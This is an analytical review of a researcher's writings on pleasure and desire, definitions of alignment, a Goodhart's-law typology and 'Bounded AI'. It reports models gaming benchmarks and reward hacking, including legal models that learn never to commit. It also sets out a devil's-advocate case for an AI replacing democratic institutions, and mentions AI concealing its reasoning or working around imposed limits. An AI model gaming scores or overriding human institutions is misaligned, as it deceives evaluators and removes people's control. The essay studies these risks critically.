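"Liking" depends on a few small clusters of neurons, called hedonic hot spots, where certain chemicals, mainly opioids, increase the facial reactions to sweetness. The two that seem to matter most are in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, deep in the front half of the brain. Each region also has a cold spot, where stimulation has the opposite effect. In the nucleus accumbens, the area that produces positive reactions grows when the animal is somewhere safe and shrinks when it is under stress.

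Bagiński said that his list covered only the hot spots he knew of. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) has since mapped another, in a region that receives signals about smell.

The brain system for "wanting" is more spread out than the one for "liking". Its best-known route carries dopamine from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens and neighbouring regions. The two systems overlap, and stimulating a hot spot usually increases "wanting" as well as "liking". This may be part of why the naive view works so well in everyday life.

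Much less is known about the conscious versions, and Bagiński labels most of what he writes about them as speculation. He suggests that "liking" becomes conscious liking when it is strong enough for the brain to broadcast it widely, as global workspace theory proposes for conscious experience. He also wonders whether people can consciously want something without "wanting" it, perhaps because it fits their self-image. Such a desire might still be useful if it led someone to make a plan and keep it ready until the basic motivation developed.

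### Why have pleasure at all?

"Liking" probably has a function, since natural selection would be unlikely to produce and keep separate pleasure circuits that did nothing useful. It isn't obvious what that function is, because "wanting" and a good learning mechanism might seem enough to get an animal to food and a mate. Bagiński collects several hypotheses, all tentative and compatible with one another.

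Berridge leans towards the idea that pleasure gives old motivations new targets. An animal may inherit a drive for food, but its genes can't specify everything that will turn out to be good for it. If it enjoys something new, such as a social success, pleasure can attach the old "wanting" mechanism to that as well. Berridge credits the idea partly to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who illustrates it with his own experience. Dickinson loved watermelon, but fell ill soon after eating some. A few days later he went to have it again, and it tasted awful. His taste had changed at once, but he kept wanting watermelon until he tasted it again. Experimenters have reproduced this pattern in rats.

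The salt rats' motivation, however, changed before they tasted anything. So pleasure may be one way of updating desires, but it can't be the only one.

Other explanations are more modest. Licking the lips and salivating help an animal eat and digest. In social species, the same reactions might signal to others what is good to eat, or mislead them. Pleasure might also adjust behaviour already under way, so that an animal does more of whatever has just turned out well. Bagiński thinks this last proposal is difficult to test, because an event might affect motivation directly as well as through pleasure, and an experiment may not be able to separate the two effects.

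### Are values all learned?

Bagiński compares Berridge's hypothesis to shard theory, which holds that human values are a collection of context-dependent motivations built up through reinforcement. Berridge's hypothesis differs in that some of the motivations are innate.

In a comment thread, Bagiński put a hard case to Alex Turner, who helped to develop shard theory. In many mammal species, adults avoid the young, and even females may kill them. Pregnancy changes a female's brain, largely through hormones, and as soon as she gives birth she grooms and looks after her young, although she has never done so before. Bagiński asked whether a change in her reward circuitry could explain this.

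Reinforcement could perhaps explain part of this maternal behaviour. If pregnancy made contact with the young rewarding, a mother would quickly learn to seek more of it. But reinforcement strengthens behaviour that has already occurred, so it doesn't explain why she approaches her young the first time. Turner replied that "hardcoded" hypotheses predict such behaviour better than shard theory does, and that the purely learned version "loses points", though he allowed that he might be missing some implication of the theory.

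It was a fair concession. The salt experiment is similar, since in both cases a change in the body turns aversion into attraction before the animal has been rewarded for approaching. Both cases count against any attempt to reconstruct a creature's values from its history of rewards alone, because two animals with the same history could want opposite things. Neither case shows that human values in general are innate.

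### When are two utility functions aligned?

Linda Linsefors was looking for a precise definition of alignment. Bagiński proposed that two utility functions are aligned if, with background conditions held constant, increasing one never decreases the other. Linsefors liked this because it rules out both an AI that benefits itself at our expense and one that resists our attempts to improve things for ourselves. She asked whether two functions could satisfy the condition without being identical.

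Her own answer was that they could, but only just. Suppose a person, A, cares about two quantities, $x$ and $y$:

$$U_A = 3x + y$$

An AI, B, then satisfies the condition only if its utility is some function of the same total,

$$U_B = f(3x + y), \qquad f' \geq 0$$

so that $U_B$ never falls as the total rises. B may use a different scale, but it can't put any outcome above another that A prefers. To see why, suppose that B instead has $U_B = x + 3y$. Both still regard more $x$ and more $y$ as good. Now raise $x$ by 1 and cut $y$ by 2:

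$$\Delta U_A = 3 - 2 = +1, \qquad \Delta U_B = 1 - 6 = -5$$

A would welcome this change and B would resist it. If B cuts $x$ by 1 and raises $y$ by 1, B gains 2 and A loses 2. Linsefors added that this conflict remains even if both are content with "enough" of each quantity. One can model that by replacing $x$ and $y$ with S-shaped curves that level off, and in theory some trades still benefit one and hurt the other.

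The result holds only if $x$ and $y$ can change together. If only one could vary at a time, $3x + y$ and $x + 3y$ would never conflict. Bagiński's phrase about constant background conditions could mean that only one varies at a time, but a powerful AI could presumably trade one thing for another, so Linsefors's reading is the one to worry about.

The condition is also too weak in one respect, because an AI that wouldn't help anyone can satisfy it. If $f$ is constant, B is indifferent to everything and passes, since nothing that helps A can lower B's utility.

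Linsefors thought this kind of outcome-based definition had a more practical limitation, because it describes the result people want but doesn't help them build it. She had earlier tried to describe alignment in terms of an AI's internal properties. That approach is more useful to a designer, but she thought the properties she had chosen didn't capture what people want.

It is also unclear what $U_A$ should be, because Bagiński's review casts doubt on whether a person has a single ranking of outcomes. If someone's "wanting" favours another hour on the phone and their considered wanting favours sleep, an AI can't satisfy the condition for both.

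### Whose preferences would the AI serve?

The same difficulty arises between people. Suppose one person values $3x + y$ and another values $x + 3y$. An AI aligned with both, in the sense above, would need a utility function that never falls when either person's utility rises. Only a constant function meets this condition, so an AI that does anything useful for both people has to favour one at times or compromise between them.

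Societies already have ways of striking compromises, such as elections and markets. In another thread, Bagiński played devil's advocate and imagined an advanced AI that tries to do what people intend. It notices that people want the world to reflect their preferences, and that the present way of combining those preferences is poor by almost any moral standard, so it moves the world to a better way of combining them. Bagiński suggested that this would, in an important sense, be *more* democratic, because people would have more influence over their societies.

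A commenter called sanyer accepted that this was possible but thought it improbable. Sanyer was concerned about an AI aligned with its creators, or with whoever controlled it when it was created. Sanyer thought this was much more likely than an AI aligned with a whole country or with humanity, because the circumstances in which people create a technology always influence it.

This reply targets the argument's weak point, the assumption that the AI is working for everyone. A second objection applies even if that assumption is true. Many people think democracy requires citizens to choose their own institutions, and here the AI replaces the institutions on their behalf. Bagiński's case depends on how much influence people have afterwards. Someone who also cares who made the change could agree with him about that influence and still refuse to call the change democratic.

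## Why does optimisation go wrong, and could limited AI be safer?

An AI that maximised a person's real utility function would be aligned with that person. Designers can't write that function down, so they train AI on things they can measure, such as ratings or test scores. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first made it about monetary policy, and Marilyn Strathern later popularised the familiar wording. Bagiński wrote up a typology, based on Shovelain's ideas, that is meant to cover every way a measure can fail like this.

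### Intervention, target and measure

The typology uses three variables. The intervention $I$ is what the agent controls, the target $T$ is what it cares about, and the measure $M$ is what it can observe of the target. A school might add reading lessons ($I$) to improve children's reading ($T$), and use a test ($M$) to see whether they worked. In the causal diagram, the arrows should run

$$I \rightarrow T \rightarrow M$$

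Each variable depends on its direct causes and on a random component $U$, so $T = f(I, U)$. Intervening means setting $I$ by hand, regardless of what would normally have determined it. An agent that knows the arrows, $f$ and the probability of each value of $U$ can, in principle, work out the expected result of every option and choose the best.

A Goodhart failure occurs when the target turns out worse than the agent expected and the agent then sees that it should have intervened differently. In the typology, every such failure comes from a mistaken belief about the diagram. The agent can be wrong about which variables influence which (an error of structure), how they do so (an error of function), or the probabilities of the parts left to chance (an error of randomness).

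The post illustrates its definition with a fruit basket. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the agent wants exactly 60 fruits and expects 20 that aren't apples, so it adds 40 apples.

| Error | What the agent gets wrong | Fruits it ends up with | Apples it should have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Someone removes one other fruit for every two apples added | 40 | 60 |
| Function | Half the apples spoil | 40 | 80 |
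| Randomness | The other fruits usually number 50, not 20 | 90 | 10 |

(In the first row the answer is 60 because the other fruits have all gone by the fortieth apple.)

Now suppose that more fruit is always better and the agent can add up to 100 apples. If it adds $a$ apples, the expected total is

$$E[\text{total}] = a + E[\text{other fruits}]$$

The second term doesn't depend on $a$, so the agent should add 100 apples whether it expects 20 other fruits or 50. It will be wrong about the total but will still have made the best choice, so this isn't a Goodhart failure.

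The other two errors wouldn't change the choice in this example, since extra apples would still mean more fruit. But some errors of function would change it, for instance if more than 50 apples broke the basket. Errors about chance can matter just as much when chance affects what the intervention does. Suppose each mouldy apple also spoils two other fruits. If one apple in ten is mouldy, adding ten apples adds nine good fruits and spoils two. If half are mouldy, it adds five and spoils ten, so the agent should add none.

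### When the mistake happens

The typology also sorts failures by how the belief came to be wrong. In a learning failure, the agent was wrong from the start. For example, doctors once advised keeping small children away from allergens, which prevented the immune system from learning which foods were safe. In a transfer failure, the belief was right when the agent formed it, but the world has since changed, perhaps because somebody adapted to the agent. In a non-interference failure, the agent's own action seems to break the relationship it relied on, as when adding apples prompts someone to remove other fruit. Combining each of these three with structure, function or randomness gives nine kinds of failure.

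Bagiński admits that non-interference failures are strictly impossible, because acting on a variable in a correct diagram can't change the diagram. If the relationship seems to break, the diagram must have left something out, so the failure is a learning failure that shows up only when the agent acts. The separate category is still useful in practice, because an agent that only watches baskets will never meet the person who removes fruit.

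Read literally, the definition of failure counts some cases of bad luck as Goodhart failures. An agent with accurate beliefs can be unlucky and afterwards wish that it had chosen differently, even though it made no mistake.

### Garrabrant's four types

Scott Garrabrant's earlier classification, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, has four types, and its examples use height as a proxy for basketball skill. Bagiński's post places each type in the new scheme.

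| Type | Basketball example | Place in the typology |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6′3″ | The intervention also affects the measure directly, bypassing the target |
| Causal | Someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller | Structure: the intervention doesn't influence the target |
| Extremal | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk | Function: the usual relationship fails at extreme values |
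| Adversarial | Aspiring players lie about their height | Transfer: the environment has changed since the agent learned about it |

The regressional type fits Bagiński's definition badly. It arises because choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. *Goodhart Taxonomy* advises still choosing the highest-scoring option when this is the only problem, and *Constructing Goodhart* reaches the same conclusion about unrelated noise of roughly constant size. The score will overestimate the option's quality, but no better choice is available, so nothing has failed by Bagiński's definition.

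None of the four types is simply an error about probabilities, so the typology adds something. One of Bagiński's examples is a planner who underestimates how often very severe accidents happen and so prepares too little for the worst ones.

### Is the typology complete?

The post calls its list of causes complete, and in one sense it must be. A causal diagram consists of its structure, its functions and its random parts, so an agent that has all three right and can do the calculation has nothing else to get wrong.

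A reader asked for examples in real data, such as language models that improve on benchmarks published before their training but not on later ones. In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, Ruder reports that GPT models did much better on coding problems released before their training data ended than on later ones. If the test questions are in the training data, training can raise the score without raising ability, and anyone who treats the score as a measure of ability makes a structural error.

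The reader also asked whether the typology could explain why larger models might do better on future benchmarks. An explanation could fit in three places in the typology, but the typology doesn't predict whether greater size would help or hurt. Size may even make matters worse. Reiter (2025), in *do llms cheat on benchmarks*, cites a study in which GPT-5 cheated more often on coding than any other model tested.

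A more recent case shows that the categories can overlap. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examines legal reasoning models trained on a score that rewards surface features of an answer and has no penalty for declining to commit. The paper proves that the best policy under any such score is never to commit. After training, the models scored higher, but their answers were no better. The answers had more citations and jargon, and avoided conclusions.

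This could be a structural error, because the designers missed a path from training to the score that runs through style. It could equally be an error of function. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a proxy often tracks quality early in training, then fails once strong optimisation reaches kinds of output that the evaluator has rarely seen. The classification depends on whether the diagram has a separate variable for style. Markov blankets had a similar problem, since adding a tendon to the diagram changed whether the doctor's hammer was part of the patient's boundary. So the typology may cover every failure, but some failures fit more than one category.

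The mathematics of Goodhart's law supports part of the approach. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, find that learning without taking account of the causal structure does lead to a gap between the goal and the proxy. But other results show how much the typology leaves out. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and ask what happens to the average goal when one accepts only cases with a measure above $m$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are jointly normally distributed and $G$ varies more, then for large $m$

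$$E[G \mid M > m] \sim \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\ m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of $G$ and $\xi$, and $c$ is their covariance. With $a = 4$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, raising the bar by one point raises the average goal by about 0.8. Among the accepted cases, the correlation between measure and goal fades towards zero, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome "benign".

Their second case ends very differently. The goal has an average of 1, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Large discrepancies also tend to go with small values of the goal. Here

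$$E[G \mid M > m] \sim \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{k-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible discrepancy and a higher $k$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $k = 3$, accepting only measures above 10 cuts the average goal from 1 to about 0.01. This is the "strong" form of the law, in which optimising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

Earlier work that assumed the discrepancy was independent of the goal gave simpler advice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on the discrepancy's tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises optimising at full speed if the discrepancy has a light tail, but holding back if it has a heavy one. The 2025 result complicates this advice because, in its second case, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. With $k = 4$, the average goal drops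 to about 0.001.

In either case, the typology can classify an agent's mistakes as errors about how the discrepancy depends on the goal or about its probabilities. But it doesn't distinguish a mistake that loses a fifth of the expected gain from one that loses nearly all of it. A designer deciding how hard to optimise needs to know the size of the loss more than the type of error.

### What Bounded AI means

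If nobody can rule out such mistakes in advance, another approach is to limit the damage they can do. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, Bagiński starts by supposing that people will neither slow AI down much nor learn in time to align arbitrarily powerful systems. He wants a plan in case this is true, without claiming that it is.

Bagiński borrows the researcher Adam Shimi's description of alignment as the problem of handling effects on the world that are of unknown size and that nobody can interrupt. An effect might be impossible to interrupt because it happens too fast or because stopping it would take worldwide coordination. If this is the problem, one answer is to build systems whose effects are of known size and can be interrupted.

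Bagiński first defines Bounded AI loosely, as AI that can have effects large enough to realise the benefits of superintelligence, but whose effects stay within a chosen domain and satisfy constraints that prevent serious damage there. AI is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its abilities low enough to rule out catastrophe.

The more exact definition uses a four-part specification of how large the system's effects can be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people can interrupt them in each place. A system is a Bounded AI if people can infer from this specification that deploying the system won't cause unacceptable damage. Whether it qualifies therefore depends on what people know as well as on the machine, so the same program could stop qualifying if someone discovered a new way for it to affect the outside world.

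On this definition, a Bounded AI is safe as long as the specification is true, but a useful one may not be possible. Bagiński pictures a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities, high enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence but too low, in the dangerous combinations, to cause a catastrophe. It is a conjecture that the zone contains enough useful systems, and he lists whether it exists at all as an open question.

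### What such systems might look like

An existing example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is valuable to biologists, and Bagiński argues that it won't cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

His hypothetical laboratory assistant would go further, searching the literature for possible drugs, designing experiments and testing the drugs on cells or miniature organs. A trusted person or a non-AI system would check each experiment before it ran. The assistant would need to understand biochemistry, but it must not be good at modelling human psychology or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Full trials on animals and people would still follow, because Goodhart's law is a risk even within the assistant's domain: searching too hard might turn up a drug that does well in every early test but proves disastrous.

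An AI surgeon would rehearse its actions on a simulation of the patient's body and hand over to a human when both the uncertainty and the possible harm were large. It would need to plan an operation without understanding the simulation well enough to exploit it.

The software engineer is a harder case. Bagiński wants it to write and test programs without being able to insert security holes on purpose. But an engineer who can recognise and repair a security hole knows most of what it takes to create one. He calls domains like this "high-risk" because the abilities that bring the benefits are hard to separate from those that cause the damage. He also puts medical research in this group, so the laboratory assistant is also less straightforward than it looks.

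Other domains are unsuitable for Bounded AI because designers don't understand them well enough to bound a system's effects there. Bagiński thinks this rules out automating alignment research as a whole. A Bounded AI might still do parts of that research, if people can check the results.

### Would anyone build it?

Bagiński writes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aren't interested in systems that are safe because they are bounded. He thinks these companies see general AI as the best route to the benefits of superintelligence, so they keep developing whatever they expect to be most profitable and concentrate their safety work on short-term risks. He hopes that a convincing bounded alternative, with little loss of short-term profit, would weaken the idea that everyone must race to general AI.

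He compares bounded AI with Tool AI, Holden Karnofsky's 2012 idea of systems that calculate and recommend but leave every action to a person. One objection to Tool AI was that a system that acts for itself is often more useful, so its owners would be tempted to let it. Bounded AI reduces this temptation by allowing independent action within a domain, but owners still have a reason to extend that domain. For example, a company whose assistant does well in the laboratory may want it to handle purchasing too.

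A commenter doubted that limited systems would change what others do. The commenter argued that a world reasonable enough to stop once it had valuable AI wouldn't be rushing ahead now, and that convincing the leading laboratories wouldn't be enough because many others would soon be able to build dangerous systems. The commenter thought a bounded AI should aim at a "pivotal act", a decisive action that stops anyone from building such systems. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in use, so it might be possible to change that view. This addresses whether the leading companies would be willing to stop, but not the growing number of others able to build dangerous systems.

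The same commenter asked how the idea differed from corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction. The reply was that these systems would not be powerful enough to need full corrigibility. This makes the proposal easier than designing a corrigible superintelligence, but its safety depends entirely on keeping the systems' abilities low.

### Can an AI be brilliant at only one thing?

In early 2025 Bagiński had some evidence that an AI can be strong in some abilities and weak in others. OpenAI's o1 model could answer PhD-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks. He also pointed out that language models had so far had only a limited effect on the economy.

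Much of this evidence is now out of date. As of December 2026, the leading general-purpose models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics. The models' abilities are still uneven, but few developers could now rely on a strong model being too incompetent outside its job to do harm. Developers who wanted a limited model would have to impose the limits themselves, for example by excluding material about politics and society from a drug-research model's training data. They would also have to compete with general models that can do the same work without such limits.

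Human intelligence offers mixed evidence on whether an AI could be generally capable but lack a particular ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core. Bagiński points out, though, that dyslexia and dyscalculia can impair one ability while leaving general intelligence intact. But a clever person with dyscalculia can use a calculator, and a capable AI might likewise work around a gap that its designers left on purpose. It might also conceal its reasoning, which Bagiński lists among the reasons his proposal could fail.

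He had argued about the same question with Steve Byrnes in the comments on *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski worried that "slop", AI output that is convincing but wrong, would persuade people to adopt bad safety plans, and he wanted to make AI more reliable even though this would probably speed up AI in general.

Bagiński restated the case in terms of timing. On this account, AI will by default become useful for safety research at about the time it becomes dangerous, so researchers will have little time to use it safely. They would have more time if some work brought the useful abilities forward by three days for every day it brought the dangerous ones forward. Suppose both would otherwise arrive on the same day. If the work brings the dangerous abilities forward by 30 days, the useful ones arrive 90 days early, and researchers have 60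 days to use them before the dangerous ones arrive. At a ratio of one to one, both arrive 30 days early and researchers gain no extra time.

Byrnes put the ratio at one to one. He thought the main thing missing from dangerous superintelligence was the ability to form a correct understanding of any complex domain, and that fixing slop meant supplying that ability. Demski focused on where abilities stop. In his view, a sloppy AI does very well on the tasks people can easily test and then fails abruptly beyond them, so people trust it too far. More reliable AI would spread to new tasks faster, but with fewer of these hidden failures. Byrnes answered that any route to superintelligence must eventually include this improvement. Making it early would leave more time afterwards only if another obstacle remained, and he could see none, so he thought safety researchers should leave it to others.

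Bagiński mostly agreed with Byrnes about the missing ability, but thought that an AI might master one or a few complex domains without mastering them all, and that these could include whatever domain safety research needs most. The AI wouldn't have to reason well about minds, because it might help enough by producing new mathematical concepts for a human researcher to sort through. He acknowledged that Byrnes might have other assumptions that would still make the ratio one to one.

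Bounded AI also depends on whether understanding can develop one domain at a time. If it can, the laboratory assistant is possible, and so is a ratio better than one to one. If understanding biochemistry deeply takes a general ability to understand anything, an AI that can discover drugs could also learn to manipulate people or break into computers, and the Goldilocks Zone would be very small or empty. The breadth of today's leading models is some evidence for Byrnes's view, but not conclusive, because their developers train them to be broad. AlphaFold is only weak evidence for Bagiński's view, since predicting a protein's shape takes much less understanding than deciding which drug to try next and working out why the last one failed.
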